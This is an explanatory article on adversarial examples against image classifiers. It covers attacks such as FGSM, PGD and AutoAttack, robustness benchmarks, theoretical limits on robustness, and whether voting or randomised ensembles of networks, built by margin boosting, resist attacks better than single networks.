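# Ensembles of neural networks as a defence against adversarial attacks, and how margin boosting builds them

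## What is an adversarial attack, and how is robustness to it measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network (a program that computes its answer from millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) labels a photograph "cat". An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network labels it "dog". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one altered picture often fools several networks, even when they differ in design and learned from different data. Researchers call this transferability.

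Nobody has a complete defence against adversarial attacks. One proposed defence is an ensemble, a group of networks that decide together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* that a single network usually lacks the power to resist every attack, and they build an ensemble by a procedure called margin boosting. Many earlier ensemble defences looked strong until someone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Any claim that an ensemble is robust therefore depends heavily on how researchers measured its robustness.

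### Scores, labels and loss

An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. If a picture of a cat gets 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for frog, the label is cat. To turn the scores into probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

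Error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Here the loss is about 0.35. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and alters the picture to raise it. If the network gives the altered picture scores of 1.2 for cat and 1.6 for dog, the loss rises to about 0.96 and the predicted label changes from cat to dog.

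### What the attacker may change

Without a limit on the changes, an attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture of the cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set, the set of all changes an attacker may make. The most common choice, called an l-infinity ball, lets each pixel value move up or down by at most a fixed amount ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is 8, or 8/255 when the scale runs from 0 to 1.

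Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can have a large effect. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01 the score moves by about 0.96, nearly the whole gap between cat and dog in the example above. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. They argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this single step with ε = 0.25 gave one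 type of network an error rate of 89.4%.

The quantity a defender wants to keep small is the adversarial risk. Ordinary risk is the expected loss over pictures x and their correct labels y. Adversarial risk takes the worst case for each picture first, and only then averages:

adversarial risk = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in B of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here B is the perturbation set, δ is one perturbation from it and L is the loss.

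### One step of projected gradient descent

FGSM makes a single large move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time, so it can follow a loss surface that bends. (It climbs the loss; the word "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) The rule for one step is:

new x = Π( x + α × sign of the gradient )

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any pixel that has left the perturbation set.

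In a three-pixel example, the original values are 100, 200 and 50, each pixel may change by at most 8, and the step size is 2. After a few steps the attack has reached 107, 193 and 50, where the gradient is 0.3, −0.02 and 0.8. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first and third pixels by 2 and lowers the second by 2, which gives 109, 191 and 52. The first pixel may not exceed 108 and the second may not fall below 192, so the projection returns 108, 192 and 52, and the next step starts from there. PGD-20 takes 20 of these steps, typically from a random starting point within the limit.

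### Adversarial training

If an attack can find bad inputs, a network can train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over weights θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in B of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training pictures, PGD first searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, which approximates the inner maximum. An ordinary training update then lowers the loss on the perturbed pictures. Because the update changes the network, PGD has to search afresh for the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

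The network's robustness depends on the strength of the inner attack used in training. When trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD. It did much better when trained with seven PGD steps. The table gives the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation limit of 8.

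| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |

The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures after normal training, so the robustness came at a price in clean accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

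The last two rows of the table describe black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights. The attacker can compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target, or can query the target repeatedly and observe its scores. A white-box attacker has the design, the weights and the details of the defence, and can compute gradients directly. Most research on defences assumes the white-box case, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret. In the table, the same seven-step attack left 86.0% accuracy when the attacker used a normally trained substitute, but only 50.0% when the attacker had the target network itself.

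### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a named attack. This is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed. Certified robustness, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, gives a lower bound.

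The measured figure can be very far from the true one, usually because of gradient masking, where a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient although adversarial examples still exist. Rescaling the scores is enough to cause it. Multiplying all scores by 100 turns the cat's into 200, 100 and −100 without changing any picture's label. But the probability of cat now rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

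Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
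- The attack falls short of 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation.

The network of Mądry and colleagues shows none of these, and Athalye and colleagues did not overturn its reported robustness.

### AutoAttack and the usual test

Defenders used to choose and tune their own attacks, which invited flattering results even from people acting in good faith. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed suite that needs no tuning. They called it AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in order, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to turn:

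1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. The loss divides one gap between scores by another, so rescaling the scores has no effect on it.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random and uses no gradients at all, so masked gradients cannot stop it.

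A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One model kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack but only 40.22% under the full suite, which shows why a single attack is not enough. The accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

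The usual test is AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. In April 2026 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed a normally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses the same test on a much smaller network and reports 50.45% robust accuracy.

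A perfect score is probably not attainable on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network misclassified, and judged 727 of them invalid as test cases. Assuming that people would classify all the other pictures correctly, they estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also argues that changes of 8/255 are so strong that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on such small pictures may not carry over to larger ones. These objections matter more for judging deployed systems than for comparing two defences under the same rules.

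AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which raises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct one. Combined with a targeted form of Auto-PGD, PMA lowered AutoAttack's results on ten leading CIFAR-10 models by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the running time. A set of 17 attacks lowered them by 0.07 to 0.99 points. The largest drop came from a model that mixes the outputs of two networks. The other nine lost at most 0.18 points, so AutoAttack seems close to the best that current attacks can do against ordinary adversarially trained networks. The two-network model is only one case, but it is a reason to read AutoAttack figures for ensembles with more caution.

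Corrections can be bigger when a defence has unusual parts. RobustBench lists a model whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with adversarial examples made for the plainer network it was built on. This black-box attack beat the white-box ones, which is one of the symptoms above.

### Two ways to combine networks

An averaged ensemble runs every member on the input and combines the results. Zhang and colleagues define two versions. In the first, each member votes for one class, and the class with the largest weighted share of the votes wins, with weights that add up to 1. In the second, the ensemble picks the class with the highest weighted sum of the members' scores. The second version is easier to attack with gradients, because the sum changes smoothly with the pixels. The weighted vote changes only when some member's label changes, so its gradient is zero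 almost everywhere. An attacker who relies on that gradient will overrate the defence, and should use the members' underlying scores instead.

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input and returns that member's label. Suppose a perturbation fools one of three equally weighted networks. The averaged ensemble, which takes a majority vote, is always right, while the randomised one is wrong a third of the time. If the perturbation fools two of the three, the averaged ensemble is always wrong, while the randomised one is right a third of the time.

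A randomised ensemble draws a member at random on each run, so the same picture can get different labels, and researchers report robust accuracy as an average over the draws. The usual white-box attacker knows the members and their probabilities but not which member will be drawn next, so a sensible attack follows the average gradient over many draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested various randomised defences, and found robust accuracy below the published figure in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that tests them reliably.

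## Why does a single network fall short?

Zhang and colleagues claim that one network usually lacks the power to resist every attack. This can mean four things. The network may have too few parameters (adjustable weights). The training procedure may be unable to reliably find a robust predictor among those it can choose from. Robustness may conflict with accuracy on unaltered pictures. Or a network may be robust on its training pictures but lose much of that robustness on new ones.

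Of these problems, only having to choose from a restricted set is a direct reason to let several predictors vote. A shortage of parameters is a reason to use a larger network, and robustness that drops on new pictures is mainly a reason to use more data. A true conflict between robustness and accuracy would limit an ensemble as much as a single network.

### Too few parameters

Mądry and colleagues used the handwritten digits of MNIST to test how a network's size affects its robustness. They started with a network whose first two layers had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks learned to read digits accurately with normal training, but when trained against PGD, they gave every digit the same label. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell.

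They offered a geometric explanation. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point becomes a small square covering everywhere an attacker can move it, the line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more, and a network needs more parameters to represent it.

Two early papers disputed this. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argued that the networks of Mądry and colleagues left much of their capacity unused and that surplus capacity is a liability. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reported that extra filters helped against attacks that follow the gradient of the loss but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

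Larger networks have since tended to do better under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists four networks from a single 2021 paper, each trained with one million synthetic images. WideResNet is a common design for this task, and the first number in a WideResNet's name is its number of layers and the second is its width.

| Network | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (a smaller design) | 56.66% |
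| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% |

The last step, from 70 layers to 106, added less than half a point. Layout matters as well as size. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reached 61.10% with a network of 147 million parameters, while an earlier network with 267 million reached 60.07%.

### The law of robustness

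Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, expressed the link between size and robustness mathematically. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If a function outputs +1 for a picture and has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker must change the picture by a distance of at least 2/L to bring the output to −1, so a smaller L means a more robust function.

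Their theorem concerns a function f with p parameters, fitted to n training examples with d input values each:

if the average of (f(x) − y)² over the training set ≤ σ² − t, then Lip(f) ≥ c × (t/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the average squared error that would remain even for someone who knew the expected label of every input. The number t measures how far the fit goes below that noise level, and c hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

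- The function changes smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. Bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions have this property.
- The labels contain some noise.

A function with about n parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √d. Reducing the constant to a fixed size requires about n × d parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits the data smoothly, so the bound is close to the best possible.

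To see why the theorem holds, suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry keeps its output near a single value on most inputs, so it can rarely output both +1 and −1, and the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times that bound. A family with p parameters behaves like one with log N of about p, so a good fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the square root in the theorem.

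Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but they guessed that the images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions. The law would then require between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. The same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, when the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

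These figures are weak evidence about any particular network. The theorem covers training error and Euclidean distance, whereas benchmarks measure accuracy on new images under an l-infinity limit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extended the law to data without isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gave explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Because that factor is so small, the law is a better guide to how network size must grow than to how many parameters a given task needs.

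None of this is a reason to prefer an ensemble to a larger network. Under the theorem, five networks whose scores are averaged count as one function with five times the parameters. The lower bound on its Lipschitz constant therefore falls by a factor of √5, as it would for a single network five times as large.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute adversarial examples to the wide range of pictures a network classifies with confidence, not to its parameter count. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Each class therefore extends through almost the whole space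 of possible pictures, so any photograph of a cat has "dog" pictures close by. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. If this is right, a larger network or an ensemble helps only to the extent that training narrows the range of pictures it classifies with confidence.

### Choosing from a restricted set

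In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked what a learner can achieve if it must pick its predictor from a fixed class, such as all possible settings of one network's weights. They call such a learner proper, and one that may return a predictor from outside the class improper.

In ordinary classification, a proper learner is good enough whenever learning is possible. Whether a class can be learned depends on its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can pick the member with the fewest training errors, and that member will do nearly as well on new data as the best member of the class.

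This guarantee fails under attack. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when the class contains a predictor that makes no errors under attack. For any proper learner and any number of training examples, there is a data distribution on which the predictor the learner chooses has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

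The construction uses points so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Every predictor correctly labels all these points "+". Inside the perturbation sets of some points, however, predictors have flaws, which are isolated spots they label "−". No two predictors share a flaw. The learner can reject any predictor with a flaw near a training point, but it cannot determine which of the remaining predictors have flaws near points it has not seen.

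A vote solves this at once. At any spot at most one predictor is wrong, so three different predictors voting together are right everywhere.

The same paper proves that voting works in general. For any class with finite VC dimension and any perturbation set, the following procedure learns robustly:

1. For every small subset of the training examples, find a member of the class that is right on that subset under all perturbations. This gives a finite pool of predictors.
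2. Expand the training set to include every perturbed version of every example. There may be infinitely many, but they fall into finitely many groups on which the same members of the pool err. Keep one point from each group.
3. Note that for any weighting of these points, some predictor in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3.
4. Run a boosting algorithm, which repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier choices got wrong and adds a predictor that does well on the new weighting. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right at every point.
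5. Thin out the collection. A smaller sample of the predictors shifts each share by less than 1/18, so more than half are still right at every point.

The procedure ends in a majority vote because the third step guarantees only that, for each weighting, some predictor is right most of the time. Different weightings may need different predictors, and no single one has to be right everywhere. Boosting combines these predictors into a vote that is right at every perturbed training point. The result also carries over to new data, because a limited number of training examples is enough to reconstruct the vote. However, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

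This is the best theoretical argument for an ensemble, but it has two limits. First, the difficult class is artificial, and the theorem does not show whether networks trained on photographs behave like it. Second, a predictor outside the class can still be a single neural network, because a wider network can contain five smaller ones and add up their votes. The theorem supports a training method that builds a vote from predictors that compensate for one another's errors. It does not show that training a wider network end to end would miss an equally good solution.

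### A conflict with accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues gave the standard example of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy in 2018. In a numerical version, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

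An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, which makes a classifier that uses this average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy. In this example, no classifier, including a larger network or an ensemble, can come close to 100% clean accuracy without its robust accuracy falling towards zero.

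Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in standard image datasets, images from different classes are more than twice the usual perturbation limit apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists in principle, and the loss of accuracy must come from how people train networks. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, points to one possible source in the design of the final layer. The usual layer responds strongly to small differences in the features it receives, which helps it tell classes apart but also helps an attacker. A layer that compares distances is less sensitive, but also worse at telling classes apart.

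The loss of clean accuracy is large in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points.

Mixing an accurate network with a robust one can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, and two such mixtures rank high on the leaderboard. The better of them, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images has 93.25% and 70.69%, so the mixture is about two points higher in clean accuracy and one point lower in robust accuracy.

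But single networks have also improved in both clean and robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy for a vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Training used TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a higher value of the setting β puts more weight on robustness. Lowering β from 6 to 3 on a smaller transformer raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. The two measures may conflict in principle, but current networks have not yet reached the point where every gain in one lowers the other.

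### Robustness that fades on new pictures

A network can resist nearly every attack on its training pictures and still fail against many attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this pattern in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then declines, while on training pictures it keeps improving. Their remedy was to stop training early. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training scores 53.42% on the leaderboard, slightly more than the 53.08% of TRADES, a more elaborate method, though it used a network twice as wide. Bubeck and Sellke saw a link to their own law, which applies only to functions that fit the training data more closely than the noise in the labels allows, so it does not apply to a network that stops training before that point.

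Learning to be robust also seems to take more data. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) on telling apart two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough to learn this, however large d is, but learning to do it robustly takes at least on the order of √d / log d examples.

The gains from extra data on CIFAR-10 are as large as those from extra size. One research group entered the same design, WideResNet-70-16, on the leaderboard twice. Without extra data it has 57.14% robust accuracy, and with extra data 65.87%. Most recent records rely on synthetic pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack:

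| Share of synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Transformers need a lot of data, so the effect is probably smaller for other designs. Still, a single network gained 17 points without changing its structure. Averaging several networks can reduce some of the random variation from training, which is a modest reason to use an ensemble when data are scarce and a weaker one when a generator can supply 50 million more images.

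### Where single networks stand

Wu and colleagues' transformer has the highest robust accuracy of the single networks here, although the RobustBench leaderboard did not list it in April 2026. The table compares it with the leading single networks on that leaderboard, all on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
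| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

MeanSparse, an extra operation added to a finished network, appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operation reduced that to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's robust accuracy. The best robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 are far lower, at 42.66% for the top entry on RobustBench and 44.07% for a transformer from Wu and colleagues.

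The networks labelled WideResNet-94-16 and WideResNet-82-8 come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with size and data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted this formula to the loss:

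loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. Better synthetic images lower both E and the second term. With good images, the best use of ten times the computing power is to make the network and the dataset each about three times larger.

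By this standard, earlier record holders were too large for their data. WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters, beat a network of 267 million by almost a percentage point using the same training compute. Lack of capacity therefore explains the shortfall only up to a certain size, beyond which the networks had too few training images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also use the formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people, even with perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their record network. The prediction is less certain for other designs, because they fitted the formula only to WideResNets and a transformer has since passed their record. The human estimate is also rough, because it rests on three raters, all from the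 research team.

The test itself partly limits the score, because it includes attacked pictures that the team judged invalid. Without them, the record network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. These pictures would limit an ensemble's score too. If the 90% estimate is about right, no defence can gain much more than 15 points over the best single network on this test.

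## When can a group of networks withstand an attack that defeats each member?

Zhang and colleagues describe a small case in which an attacker can fool each classifier in a group but not the group itself. The only input is the number 0, whose correct label is 1, and the attacker may move it to any point between −1 and 1. Each available classifier outputs 0 on one interval of width 0.1 and 1 everywhere else. Every interval lies within the attacker's reach, so the attacker can fool any single classifier by moving the input into its interval.

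Suppose 20 rules get one vote each, and their intervals, laid end to end, cover the whole range. Wherever the attacker moves the input, at most one rule is wrong, or two where neighbouring intervals meet, so the correct class always gets at least 18 of the 20 votes. The vote margin (the share of votes for the correct class minus the share for the strongest wrong class) therefore never falls below 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

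As with the predictors of Montasser and colleagues, three rules are enough if their errors do not overlap. The margin is then at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Two rules are too few, because fooling one produces a tie.

With two classes and equal votes, a group of M classifiers is safe on an input exactly when no single allowed perturbation fools half or more of them. If the worst perturbation fools k members, the margin is (M − 2k)/M. With more than two classes, the correct class can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes may be split among the other classes.

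Zhang and colleagues designed the rules in this example to have weaknesses in different places. Neural networks trained on the same pictures, however, tend to share weaknesses, which is why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another.

### Groups that do worse than their members

The same counting shows that a majority vote can be less robust than each of its members. Suppose networks A, B and C classify every unaltered picture correctly. On a quarter of the pictures, a single perturbation fools both A and B. On another quarter one fools both B and C, and on a third quarter one fools both A and C. No perturbation fools any of them on the remaining quarter. Each network has 50% robust accuracy, but the majority vote has only 25%. If each network were still vulnerable on half the pictures, but no perturbation fooled two at once, the vote would have 100% robust accuracy. We can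 therefore predict very little about an ensemble's robust accuracy from its members' scores alone.

Averaging scores can also fail because a confident mistake can outweigh a less confident correct answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, construct a case in which the average is worse than both members. Each input is a pair of numbers (u, v). Classifier A gives it the score u + v, classifier B gives it u − v, and each answers "class 1" when its score is zero or more. All inputs belong to class 1, and in this version half are at (−1, 2) and half at (−1, −2).

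| Input | Score from A | Score from B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each classifier is right on half the inputs, and it stays right on those inputs under any perturbation shorter than about 0.71. Their sum is wrong on every input even without an attack, so the example shows a general weakness of averaging, which attacks can also trigger.

If every member of an averaged ensemble gives the correct class its highest score, that class also has the highest average, so a perturbed input can fool the ensemble only if it fools at least one member. The share of inputs that the ensemble loses to attack is therefore at most the sum of its members' shares. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's example, which reaches this limit, two members each lose 50% of inputs and their ensemble loses 100%.

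Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove a result in favour of averaging, and they get it by assuming that the mistakes are the hesitant answers. They compare a single multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, with an ensemble of two that averages the members' probabilities or takes the higher one for each class. The comparison covers only "ambiguous pairs", which are two examples of different classes that lie very close together. On average over these pairs and over the choice of networks, the ensemble makes fewer errors. The theorem has these assumptions:

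- The gradient of each network's loss changes only slowly as the input changes, and a quantity computed from the weights and the slopes of the activation functions stays below a fixed bound.
- With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network labels one example of the pair correctly with a probability score of at least 0.5 + 1/J, and gives the other example that same label, wrongly, with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. J is a constant above 2 that also determines how close the two examples must be.
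- Classes other than the correct one and the predicted one get low scores.

With J = 10, the dividing line is 0.6. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it only 0.42 and the wrong class 0.58. The average for the correct class is 0.56, so the ensemble is right.

This narrow result concerns the average error on given examples, with no attacker choosing the worst perturbation for the ensemble. An attacker who raises the loss of the averaged output looks for inputs where the mistaken network is the more confident one, and the second assumption excludes those inputs. The theorem also covers only two networks, as Deng and Mu acknowledge.

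### Defence as a game

An attack on a known classifier is a game in which the attacker moves last. In the interval example, the order of moves decides the outcome if each side makes one definite choice. When the defender must commit to a rule first, the attacker always wins and the error rate is 100%. The error rate drops to 0% if the attacker must commit to a point first, because the defender can then pick a rule that classifies that point correctly.

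This gap closes when both sides may choose at random. The defender can draw from 19 rules whose intervals do not touch, which just fit into the range. Any move then fools the drawn rule at most 1 time in 19. The attacker can draw from the 19 points −0.9, −0.8, …, 0.9. Every interval of width 0.1 in the range contains at least one of these points, so any rule errs at least 1 time in 19. The defender can therefore keep the error rate to at most 1/19, about 5.3%, and the attacker can keep it from falling below that, whoever moves first.

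Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is pure if both sides make definite choices and mixed if they choose at random. The 5.3% applies when one rule is drawn for each input. If all 19 rules vote instead, the group is never wrong.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked whether a deterministic defender can ever be in equilibrium. In their game there are two classes, and the defender may use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier. The attacker knows the classifier and the distribution of the data, and chooses how to move each input, by at most ε. The attacker tries to maximise

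share of inputs misclassified − λ × cost of the attack

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The cost is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves. Pinot and colleagues prove that with either cost there is no pure equilibrium.

Each side's best response gives the other a reason to change its strategy. Because the attacker is penalized for each attack, it moves only inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. This leaves no inputs of the original class in the strip beside the boundary, so the defender's best response is to give that strip the other label. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it.

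The penalty on attacks is essential here, because an equilibrium can exist without it. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two classes that form bell curves side by side. The attacker shifts every input towards the boundary, but the best boundary stays where it was, so neither side has a reason to change.

The theorem means only that no deterministic classifier is still the best reply to the attack that works best against it. It does not rule out a deterministic classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error.

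Pinot and colleagues then prove that, if the attacker does not randomise, the defender can improve on any deterministic classifier h₁ by mixing it with a second classifier, h₂. They find the best attack on h₁ and let h₂ be the best classifier against that attack. A defender who draws h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise does strictly better than with h₁ alone. When the attacker's penalty is the share of inputs moved, the theorem requires α to exceed both λ and 1 − λ.

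The defender gains by adding h₂ because this weakens attacks on h₁ without making attacks on h₂ worthwhile. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, for example, moving an input to fool only h₁ succeeds nine times in ten and yields 0.7 after the penalty of 0.2, compared with 0.8 if h₁ were used on its own. Fooling only h₂ would succeed one time in ten and yield −0.1 after the same penalty, so the attacker does not try.

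This advantage depends on the attacker incurring a penalty for attacking. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, so the mixture approaches h₁. Benchmarks measure robust accuracy without this penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture will improve it.

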